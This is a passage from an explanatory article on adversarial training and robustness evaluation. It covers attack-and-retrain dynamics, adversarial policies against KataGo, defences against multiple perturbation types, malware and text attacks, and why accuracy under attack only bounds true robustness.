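Any *b* between −1.4 and 7 satisfies both, and this is exactly the range in which the model withstands every allowed change. Rounds 1 and 2 show that neither attacked point is enough by itself.

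The weights in the table fit the data, but real training wouldn't necessarily choose them. Balcan and colleagues studied what happens when the defender always makes the best reply to the newest attack. Their defender trains a linear classifier only on attacked inputs, using a standard loss plus a penalty on large weights. They call a feature non-robust if its average for a given label is no larger than ε. The attacker can push that average to zero or past it, so the feature then points towards the wrong label, and the defender's best reply is to reverse the feature's weight. The attacker then pushes the other way. Balcan and colleagues proved that a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature always becomes zero or changes sign in the next round.

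In the two-feature example, this flipping happens to be harmless. The best weights against a single attacked point are proportional to that point, so they alternate between (7, −1) and (7, 5). The second weight changes sign every round, but the first is always larger in magnitude, and both models are robust.

The result is different with many weak features. Suppose there are 20 of them, each with the same value of 0.2 as the second feature. After an attack that moves them all to −0.1, the best reply is proportional to 0.7 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each weak one. A fresh attack moves the weak features to 0.5, and the margin is

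0.7 × 0.7 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.51

The best model against that attack has weights of 0.7 and 0.5, and the next attack again gives a margin of −0.51. Each new model misclassifies every attacked input, although a model with zero weight on the weak features would have a worst-case margin of 0.7 times its weight on the strong feature.

Balcan and colleagues saw the same collapse in an experiment with 2,000 features. One feature predicts the label correctly 70% of the time, and the rest are weak. Alternating between attack and retraining gave 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. They also trained a model with a loss that contains the exact worst-case change as a formula in the weights, so the attack is always up to date. That model was 70% accurate both on clean data and under attack, which matches the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

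### How often is often enough?

Balcan and colleagues also varied the number of weight updates between attacks when training a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. With five updates per attack and ε at about 0.25, the alternating method had about 20% robust accuracy after ten rounds, against about 80% for training with the exact formula. With one update per attack, the two methods did about equally well. A second update lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third lowered it by almost 20.

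For a linear model, the match at one update follows from the arithmetic, although they describe it as surprising. Immediately after a fresh attack, the loss on the attacked inputs has the same gradient as the exact formula. The two methods first differ at the next update, when the stored attack still targets the old weights.

So even a few updates on the same examples did real damage to this classifier. This is evidence for ordinary in-loop training, which makes one update per attack, and against long gaps between refreshes when the defender discards the old examples. It's unclear how much of this applies to deep networks. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), a study of robust overfitting, notes that proofs of this kind cover toy models and not practical training. But it argues that a similar mechanism operates in deep networks, which memorise non-robust features once the learning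 rate drops.

The theory also suggests why keeping old examples helps. At the equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues' game, the attacker moves each non-robust feature just far enough to make its average zero, rather than making the most damaging change. The feature then contains no useful signal in either direction, so the defender's best reply is to give it no weight. In the two-feature example, the equilibrium attack goes to y(0.7, 0).

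A defender who knew that attack could store it once and never refresh it. But computing it requires knowing in advance each feature's average and which features are non-robust, and nobody knows how to determine these for the features inside a deep network. A mix of old attacks can approximate the attack. For example, if five-sixths of the stored inputs are at y(0.7, −0.1) and one-sixth are at y(0.7, 0.5), the second feature averages exactly zero.

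Training on a mixture of old attacks amounts to playing against an attacker who chooses among them at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the attacker and the classifier can randomise. The proof doesn't establish how many attacks the mixture needs.

### More attacks than anyone can store

Two stored attacks were enough with one weak feature, but they aren't with two. Suppose the clean inputs are y(1, 0.2, 0.2), and the defender has kept an attack that lowered both weak features and one that raised both. Weights of (1, 2, −2) fit everything:

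| Input | Margin |
|---|---|
| Clean, y(1, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| Stored, y(0.7, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| Stored, y(0.7, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| Fresh attack, y(0.7, −0.1, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The fresh attack lowers one weak feature and raises the other, a combination that isn't in the stored set. The defender must store all four combinations to guarantee that every model that fits the data is robust. Each additional weak feature doubles that number, so with 20 weak features the defender needs more than a million stored attacks per input.

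As in the two-feature case, a defender may need fewer attacks, because training that maximizes the margin would give the weak features no weight here, even with only the two stored attacks.

### Attacking Go programs again after each defence

The board game Go offers a test of accumulated attacks on a much larger system. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The attack here is a whole style of play instead of a small change to an input, and the attacker may make any legal move. Finding an attack means training a second network over many games against a frozen copy of the target. This would take hundreds or thousands of days on a single graphics processor, so repeating it at every update is infeasible.

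*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack that later work tried to stop, targeting KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human amateur would see the danger and capture the small group first. This "cyclic" attack beat KataGo in 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the attacking network.

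KataGo searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure the amount of search in visits. It reaches superhuman strength at about 64 visits. The 97% figure is for 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of training against the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer had already been using stored positions to defend against it since December 2022, when 0.08% of KataGo's self-play training games began to start from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The starting positions were fixed, but the current network played out the rest of each game, so the training data was fresher than a stored set of images would be.

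For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and retraining on an older KataGo network. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against the newest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further against the improved network until it won most games or reached a compute limit.

Both defences worked against the attacks used in their training. The network trained on stored positions never lost to the original attacker. When KataGo's developer added positions from two newer attackers in February 2024, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. In the nine-round procedure, each version, given enough search, usually won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against.

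New attackers succeeded against both. These are their win rates at different amounts of search by the defended network, with the compute spent on training each attacker as a share of the compute spent on its target:

| Defence | New attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored positions, Dec 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Stored positions, Dec 2023 | Cyclic, further trained | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
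| Stored positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, further trained | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from an early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the original attacker | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The "gift" attack is the only one that isn't cyclic. It leads KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions stops KataGo from capturing a stone in return.

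The last two rows are the most encouraging for repeated rounds. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on those networks, also reports that both attackers won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096. Against the undefended network, the original attacker still won 72% of games at ten million visits. So nine rounds did make it harder to start a new attack.

The comparison with stored positions is imperfect, however. The cyclic attackers in the second and third rows started from an attacker that researchers had already trained against an earlier defended KataGo. The closest match among the nine-round results is the ninth-round attacker, which also built on attacks against earlier versions. Its win rates are in roughly the same range as those of the attackers in the second and third rows. The networks also differ in design and total training. These results don't establish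 that either defence is better against a persistent attacker.

The nine rounds also reduced the network's ordinary playing strength. The undefended network that Tseng and colleagues started from beat the final defended one in 66% of games. Image classifiers similarly lose clean accuracy in adversarial training, although part of the Go network's drop in strength may come from Tseng and colleagues' simplified self-play settings.

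### Why nine rounds weren't enough

The final network still beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, so forgetting doesn't explain the failure. It probably kept beating them because its training data still included games from every round. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this. The window of recent games that KataGo trains on happened to be large enough. They didn't run a version that discarded old games, so it is unknown how much keeping them helped.

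The attackers' results against older networks point to a different explanation. The ninth-round attacker could beat every earlier version of the defended network, even at high amounts of search. The weakness it used had therefore been there from the start, and eight previous attackers had not led the defence to fix it. (*GPT-Red* (2026), which trains language models as attacker and defender against each other, reports a related pattern. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender.)

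KataGo's developer gave a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the study. Cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the shape of the space inside it, the number of free points next to each group, and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Cyclic positions are also rare in ordinary self-play, so KataGo encounters too few to learn a general rule. Each attacker finds one or two combinations that work and doesn't need others to win. Weak features pose a similar problem, since each stored attack covers only one combination of changes.

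A person who understands why the ring is in danger can handle all these variations about equally well, but KataGo apparently learned them more or less one at a time, even with many examples of each.

More rounds might cover enough of the variations. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one fixed attack takes little compute, and suggested that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But in their procedure, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. They proposed looking for faster attack methods, so that a defender can train against a much larger and more varied set of attackers.

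Changing the network's design alone doesn't seem to make a Go program robust. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, without any adversarial training. A cyclic attacker fine-tuned against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo began switching its main training run to transformers in August 2026. The new networks are stronger players than the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked, but nobody seems to have published an attack on them.

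## What changes when a new attack appears

Each new attacker in the Go experiments could make the same legal moves as the one before it but used them better. Researchers also call an attack new when it makes changes the defender never considered, such as rotating a picture when earlier attackers could only adjust its pixels. Whether a new attack refutes a defence, and how the defender should respond, depends on which kind it is.

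### A better search or a different set of changes

Suppose developers claim that their network withstands any change of up to 8 units per pixel. If somebody finds a change within that limit that fools the network and that PGD had missed, the network is less robust than they claimed. Fooling the network by rotating the picture doesn't disprove the claim, because a rotation changes many pixels by far more than 8 units.

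Carlini and colleagues make it a rule that an attack paper should stay within the defence's stated threat model. A success outside that model "is not a break of the defense", but they still call such results important because the results can show that a defence has limited use in practice. The rule keeps criticism of defences fair, but real attackers don't have to follow it.

A new attack can also combine a better search with a wider set of changes, which makes its success hard to interpret. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for Android malware. Attackers can disguise a malicious app by transplanting pieces of code from harmless apps into it. The available pieces are the "capability set", and the way attackers choose among them is the strategy. Papers often introduce a new set and a new strategy together, so readers can't tell which one raised the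 success rate. *REPLICANT* therefore gives every attack in its comparison the same capability set.

### A better search over the same changes

A defender who already trains against multi-step PGD can usually leave the training as it is. Dong, Fu and colleagues ran eleven attacks with ε at 8 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. Some attacks used the network's gradients, some transferred examples from another network, and some used only the network's output probabilities. The strongest attack, a close variant of PGD, reduced accuracy to 48.3%. NATTACK, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 48.6%.

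The same attacks damaged some other defences far more. ADP, which combines several networks and trains them to make varied predictions, matched the PGD-trained network's accuracy under FGSM, at 56.0%. Its accuracy fell to 12.2% under the relative of PGD and to 2.4% under NATTACK.

Replacing the training attack makes sense when the new search is much better than the old one. McFadden and colleagues hardened malware detectors with REPLICANT, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to select which pieces of code to transplant. Neither REPLICANT nor an older attack, APG, then succeeded more than 17% of the time. Detectors hardened with APG were over five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT, although both attacks selected from the same pieces of code.

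Training on the new attack's stored outputs is a weaker response, because those outputs show only what worked on the old model. McFadden and colleagues' results suggest how much an attacker gains by running the attack again. After they trained REPLICANT against a substitute detector, reusing its learned strategy on other detectors succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than reusing the finished apps that had fooled the substitute.

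### Changes that training never covered

Image researchers usually define a perturbation set with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so "at most ε per pixel" is an ℓ∞ limit. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

ℓ∞ and ℓ1 limits allow very different attacks. With ε at 4, an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 4 units each, for a total change of 12,288. An ℓ1 attacker limited to a total change of 2,000 can't do that, but can change seven values from 0 to 255.

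Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generalises to threat models it wasn't meant for, but they tested only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested many more in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 51.0% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, 59.4% under ℓ2 attacks, and 6.3% under StAdv, which bends an image by shifting its pixels slightly. Its accuracy under nine other kinds of change, including artificial snow and altered colours, ranged from 20.6% to 75.9%. They don't give figures for an undefended network on these attacks, so it's unclear how much of this accuracy came from the training.

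Leading image models are also vulnerable to attacks that use a different norm from the one they were trained against. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench against attacks in several norms. When each model was scored on its worst norm, robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞ attacks alone. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage to models trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

Raising ε also changes the perturbation set, even if the norm stays the same. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained at one ε do substantially worse when the attacker uses another. A single network trained over a range of ε values, with the expected ε as an adjustable setting, outperformed the separately trained networks in every comparison, even when the setting didn't match the attack.

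### Training against several sets at once

A defender who knows about a new type of perturbation can add it to the training loop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared two ways to do this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Both methods run one attack for each perturbation type at every training step. One trains on all the resulting examples, and the other trains only on the example with the highest loss for each image.

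These are their results on CIFAR-10, with ε = 4 for the ℓ∞ attack. The rotation attack turned images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under both attacks in the column.

| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.1% | – |
| Rotation only | – | 0.0% |
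| Both, all examples | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, worst example | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on both attacks worked much better than training on either one alone, but it still scored about five points lower than separate networks, each tested only on the attack it had trained against. The weaker of the two separate networks scored 66.2% for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 pair and 71.0% for the ℓ∞ and rotation pair.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh studied the kind of data that Tsipras and colleagues had analysed. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse all of them, so a model has to rely on the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum of the weak features, at 0.04 each, only from about 400 to about 398. Against this attacker, a model has to rely on the weak features. Tramèr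 and Boneh proved that no model can have an error rate below 50% when averaged over the two attackers, which is no better than giving every input the same label. They note that real data is far more complicated, so the proof shows only that such a conflict can occur.

Adding the new attack to training can also fail because the attack stops finding inputs that fool the network. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together, and attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy to 52%. The networks had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold close to the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so a small increase doesn't affect the output and the gradient there is zero. An ℓ2 attack with a limit of 2 can raise 16 pixels by 0.5 each, well above the threshold, but PGD misses this change because it relies on the gradient. Multi-step training can therefore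 still lead to gradient masking when it combines several types of attack. Networks trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone seemed to be truly robust to those attacks.

Each added perturbation set needs its own fast attack, and computation grows in proportion to the number of sets. For ℓ1, ordinary PGD changes only one pixel per step, so Tramèr and Boneh had to design a faster attack before they could train against ℓ1 perturbations.

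An attacker can also combine changes. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a smaller pixel change, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 65.7% to 56.0%, although the network had trained on both. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy by only three points. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for a linear model, combining changes from two such norms gives the attacker no extra advantage.

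Progress since then has been slow. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of specialised networks, reached 18.2% union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100. The two earlier methods in its comparison reached 15.9% and 15.2%.

### Patches on road signs

In-loop training has done better against stickers on road signs, where the attacker may put any pattern inside a small patch but can't change the rest of the picture. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a test from 14,651 signs in real street photographs and adjusted the angle and lighting of each patch to match its sign. They trained detectors with a five-step PGD attack on the patch. To strengthen this short attack, they started it from the patch produced in the previous pass over the data.

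A 10-inch square patch made an undefended Faster R-CNN detector miss or mislabel 39.2% of the signs it had previously detected. Adversarial training reduced that rate to 5.1%. For DINO, a newer detector, it reduced the rate from 28.0% to 0.1%. These tests used one patch for each type of sign. Patches tailored to individual signs succeeded more often, at 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN and 2.7% against the trained DINO. With two 10-by-20-inch patches, the trained Faster R-CNN failed on 53.6% of signs.

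Hingun and colleagues found the results surprising and called for more research. The trained DINO missed fewer signs with a patch than without one, which they attributed to overfitting to some patches. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks that had learned to infer the label from the attack. Patches made for another adversarially trained detector also fooled the trained Faster R-CNN slightly more often (7.0%) than patches made for it (5.1%). However, the tailored patches were stronger than any transferred ones, as one would expect without gradient masking.

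The details of the perturbation set greatly affected the measured success rates. When Hingun and colleagues attacked the same trained Faster R-CNN with patches on artificial signs, without realistic lighting, the small patch succeeded 43.9% of the time instead of 5.1%. A defender who tested only on artificial signs might have concluded that the training had failed.

### Updating a model after release

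Often a new kind of change becomes known only after the defender has released a model. Dai and colleagues simulated this with a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks. When StAdv appeared, they trained the network for ten more passes over the data, running the attacks against its current weights:

| Update | Accuracy under ℓ2 | Accuracy under StAdv | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 2.1% | – |
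| StAdv only | 45.5% | 54.5% | 2.8 |
| Worst of ℓ2 and StAdv | 57.1% | 58.7% | 4.0 |

When trained only on the new attack, the network lost part of its earlier robustness, and the loss got worse with the next attack. After an update on ℓ∞ attacks alone, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% back to 11.2%. Recomputing an attack at every step keeps the examples current, but only for the types of perturbation still used in training.

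Dai and colleagues propose a penalty on how far an attack moves the network's raw output scores. With this penalty, the ℓ2-trained network classified 48.2% of images correctly under the StAdv attack before training on it, compared with 2.1% without the penalty.

The penalty has less effect on the final result. After four kinds of attack had appeared, the network trained with the penalty had 34.9% union accuracy after a total of 26.9 hours of training. Updating on the worst known attack each time, without the penalty, gave 36.0% in 26.8 hours. Training a new network on all four attacks from the start gave 37.4% but took 61.1 hours. The penalty's main benefits are some protection before the defender knows about an attack and a faster response afterward. The last update took 3.4 hours with the penalty and 8.5 hours with worst-case updates.

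Even that protection is limited. In a separate test with twelve kinds of change, no network trained against a single kind correctly classified more than 8.4% of images under all twelve.

### When the attack can't run inside the loop

Many attacks outside image classification are too slow to repeat at every training step. AIMED, which alters Windows malware, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve variants of a file and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. It takes about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD on the file's features. A single pass over 50,000 files, attacked one after another, would take 26 days.

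PGD can't directly replace AIMED because PGD works on the list of features that a detector extracts from a file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that this extraction is neither differentiable nor reversible, so attacks such as FGSM can't operate on the files themselves. An attack can run inside a training loop without gradients, but it must be fast. Some detectors have no such loop. A random forest, for instance, combines many decision trees and doesn't learn through small weight updates, so the defender can only retrain it on stored examples, perhaps in rounds.

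Attacks that require human work take even longer to produce. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced AddSent, an attack on models that answer questions about a paragraph. AddSent adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles the answer but concerns something else. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, it produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers then corrected the grammar of each sentence, and three more filtered the results. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

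Jia and Liang couldn't afford to run all this on the whole training set. They generated one uncorrected sentence for each training example, stored the results and trained a model on them together with the original data. They then tested it on AddSent and on a variant that put the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different fake answers:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with stored sentences |
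|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Variant | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. The variant refutes this defence if the defender claimed that the model could withstand any distracting sentence, but not if the claim covered only sentences at the end.

More varied stored examples can prevent that shortcut. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) places the distracting sentence at random positions and uses a wider range of fake answers. To handle sentences that swap a word for its opposite, the model also needed inputs marking how words are related, which helped only when combined with the varied data.

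### The retraining experiment in attack papers

Papers that introduce an attack often end with a short test of a defence. The researchers store the attack's outputs, retrain the model on them and report that its accuracy on adversarial inputs has risen. What this means depends on the inputs they used for the test:

| Test inputs | What high accuracy shows |
|---|---|
| Held-out outputs of the attack on the old model | The model recognises examples like those already in circulation |
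| Outputs of the same attack, rerun on the retrained model | This attack no longer works well on this model |
| Outputs of other strong attacks with the same allowed changes | The model may be robust within the perturbation set |

A model can do well on one test and badly on the next, as Thakur and colleagues found when they reran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their retrained classifier. Jia and Liang's model held up better when attacked again. Its score of 70.4 already reflects a limited re-attack, because AddSent tries several approved sentences on the model under test and keeps the most damaging one. The model's weakness appeared only when the sentences were added in a different way.

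*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial files to the training data consistently lowered the share of adversarial files that evaded detection. The researchers had repeated trouble getting the attack programs to work reliably, so a ready-made dataset is useful to other defenders, although it can't adapt to the detectors they train on it.

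*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that retraining network intrusion detectors cut the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, though the reduction varied by attack. The retraining added a third label, "Adversarial", to the original "Normal" and "Attack". The added label encourages a detector to learn the typical marks of the attacks in its training set, and a new attack may not leave those marks.

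### Cheap attacks as a substitute for realistic ones

If a realistic attack is too slow, a defender might train on a fast one that produces impossible inputs, such as network traffic with inconsistent packet counts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. The cheap attack was PGD for botnets and malware, and one that introduces typing errors for text. The realistic text attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. These are accuracies under the realistic attacks:

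| Task | No defence | Trained on cheap attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

PGD training gave the botnet detector a perfect score against FENCE, the realistic attack, although none of the PGD examples obeyed the rules of real traffic. Both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. Gradient masking could have inflated the score, because FENCE follows gradients.

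PGD barely helped for malware. Its changes to the features pointed in a different direction from AIMED's and were roughly 2,000 times smaller on Dyrmishi and colleagues' scale. But direction doesn't fully explain the results. In the text tasks, typing errors and synonyms moved the model's internal representation of a sentence in very similar directions, but the synonym examples were more widely spread, and training on typing errors gave only part of the benefit.

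Dyrmishi and colleagues also used a different procedure in each of the three domains. They ran the botnet attacks inside the training loop, generated new text examples for each pass over the data, and retrained the malware detector, a random forest, on a stored set. The table therefore can't show whether PGD failed on malware only because of the domain. It does show that a stored set of 1,500 AIMED files was far more useful against AIMED than the same number of PGD examples. If the 95.2% comes from files made to fool the original forest, it measures how well the retrained forest recognizes known changes, and a new run of AIMED might find others.

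Increasing the malware set from 1,500 to 6,000 unrealistic examples left accuracy under the AIMED attack flat, and training four times as long on typing errors never matched training on synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is too small to prove that, but the results are a good reason to train on a few hundred unrealistic examples and test the model against the realistic attack before generating many more.

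## What a robustness figure measures

Nearly every robustness figure so far is a model's accuracy under some attack. On the inputs tested, this can be higher than the model's worst-case accuracy but never lower, and the size of the gap depends on the attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, that an unsuitable attack or poor settings can make a model look more robust than it is.

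### Every attack gives an upper bound

As before, *S* is the perturbation set. If f(x) is the label that the model gives to input *x*, the worst-case accuracy is

R = share of inputs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

An attack *a* picks one change a(x) from *S* for each input. Accuracy under that attack is

A(a) = share of inputs (x, y) for which f(x + a(x)) = y

If the model gets an input right under every change in *S*, it also gets that input right under the change the attack picked. Every input that counts towards R therefore also counts towards A(a), so R ≤ A(a).

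Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, whether the change to the input comes from the model's own gradients, another model's gradients, or random sampling. Clean accuracy is also an upper bound, because an attack may leave the input unchanged. Stored examples were generated earlier, against other weights, but accuracy on them is an equally valid bound.

A valid upper bound on R can still be useless. In the earlier two-feature example, one model scored 100% on stored examples and 0% under a fresh attack, so the stored-example score was a valid bound but lay 100 percentage points above R. Knowing how far a figure lies above R is harder than knowing that it is an upper bound.

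Stored sets can also fail to meet the conditions for the bound. The changes must lie inside *S*, but an attack with no size limit may produce examples outside it. The accuracy must also be computed over every test input. Suppose an old attack fooled the old model on 600 of 1,000 test images, and the developer stored only those 600. If the new model gets 90% of them right, it fails on 60 images, so the bound for the whole test set is 94%, not 90%.

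### One network, eleven figures

Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with several attacks, all with ε at 8. Some ran on the network itself, and others on a separately trained copy. The last row comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack:

| Attack | Network attacked to make the examples | Accuracy |
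|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Ordinary copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM | Ordinary copy | 85.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | PGD-trained copy | 78.7% |
| FGSM | PGD-trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (the training attack) | The network itself | 50.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | The network itself | 46.8% |
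| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack | The released network | 44.0% |

(The released network got 87.1% of clean images right instead of 87.3%, so it may not be the identical copy.)

All of these figures are upper bounds on the same quantity. A defender who tested only with PGD examples from an ordinary network would have reported 86.0%, nearly twice the AutoAttack figure. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the attacker's access. The attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy more than FGSM when the attacker had the network itself, but much less when the examples came from the PGD-trained copy.

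Nobody has proved that 44.0% is close to the true figure, but many people have tried to lower it. Mądry and colleagues invited the public to attack their networks, and Croce and colleagues report that the best two attacks in the challenge's CIFAR-10 table were only 0.03 points apart. They also warn that researchers have tested new attacks on this network so often that some attacks may fit it unusually well.

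### Counting the worst result for each input

A tester with several attacks can get a tighter bound by counting an input as fooled if *any* of them fools it. For attacks *a* and *b*,

R ≤ share of inputs right under both a and b ≤ the smaller of A(a) and A(b)

Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools images 1 to 4 and another fools images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but the model withstands both on only four images, so the bound is 40%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-input figure. It also avoids confusion when one defence looks better against one attack and a second defence looks better against another.

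Restarting a single attack from several random points works the same way. On MNIST, with ε at 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 90.4% when they counted the worst of twenty runs. Twenty runs of 100 steps lowered the score to 89.3%.

The gain from combining different attacks varies. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack's four attacks reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% separately, and to 44.04% together, only a quarter of a point below the best single attack. On another network in Croce and Hein's tests, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.2%, the other three to 33.6%, 59.1% and 64.2%, and all four together to 29.4%. A tester who used only one of the two weakest attacks would have overstated that network's accuracy under attack by about 30 or 35 points.

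### Testing with the attack used in training

Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it, even if that attack was the strongest available. The defender has tuned the model against that attack, so a different one is probably stronger now.

The danger is obvious for fixed-set training, but it also exists for in-loop training. The tester computes new examples on new images, but uses the same search as in training, with the same number of steps, step size and loss. Thousands of training updates have adjusted the weights to make this particular search fail. Rerunning it on test images shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but not whether the model is robust or masked.

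Mądry and colleagues' network was 50.0% accurate under the training attack and 44.0% accurate under AutoAttack, so the training attack overstated its robustness by a modest 6 points. For the collapsed FGSM networks described earlier, the overstatement accounted for nearly all of the accuracy measured with the training attack.

A re-attack is in one respect a fairer test of a fixed-set model than of one trained on recomputed attacks. Fixed-set training never ran the attack against the weights it was adjusting, so it could not directly favor weights that make the attack fail without making the model robust, though such masking could still arise by accident.

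The test attack should therefore differ from the training attack in more than name. Carlini and colleagues point out that PGD and the basic iterative method are almost the same attack apart from the random start, so running both adds little. They also list checks that catch a failing attack:

- Doubling the number of steps shouldn't lower accuracy much further. If it does, the attack hasn't finished. At ε = 8, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet may need anything from under 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1.
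- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't, and both should beat random noise.
- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when ε is very large.

The last check works because an attacker who may move each pixel by half its range can turn every image the same flat grey, and a classifier has to give all of them one label. With ten equally common classes, worst-case accuracy can't exceed 10%. Yet the reported accuracy of one defence, which combined several networks using an error-correcting code, was nearly 40% at that ε. The accuracy curve should have fallen much further, but the defence's developers took the fall as evidence that the robustness was genuine. A better attack at a much smaller ε cut accuracy from the reported 57% to under 5%.

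### Attacks designed for one defence

That attack comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and pushed the accuracy of every one well below what its developers had reported. Almost all the developers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. The researchers chose the defences to cover different ideas rather than at random, but they published the result for every defence they chose.

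Two cases involved in-loop adversarial training combined with another defence.

In k-Winners-Take-All, each layer of the network keeps its *k* largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes in abrupt jumps. The gradient gives an attacker the slope at the current image but no information about the loss beyond the next jump. The adversarially trained version had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by estimating the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps.

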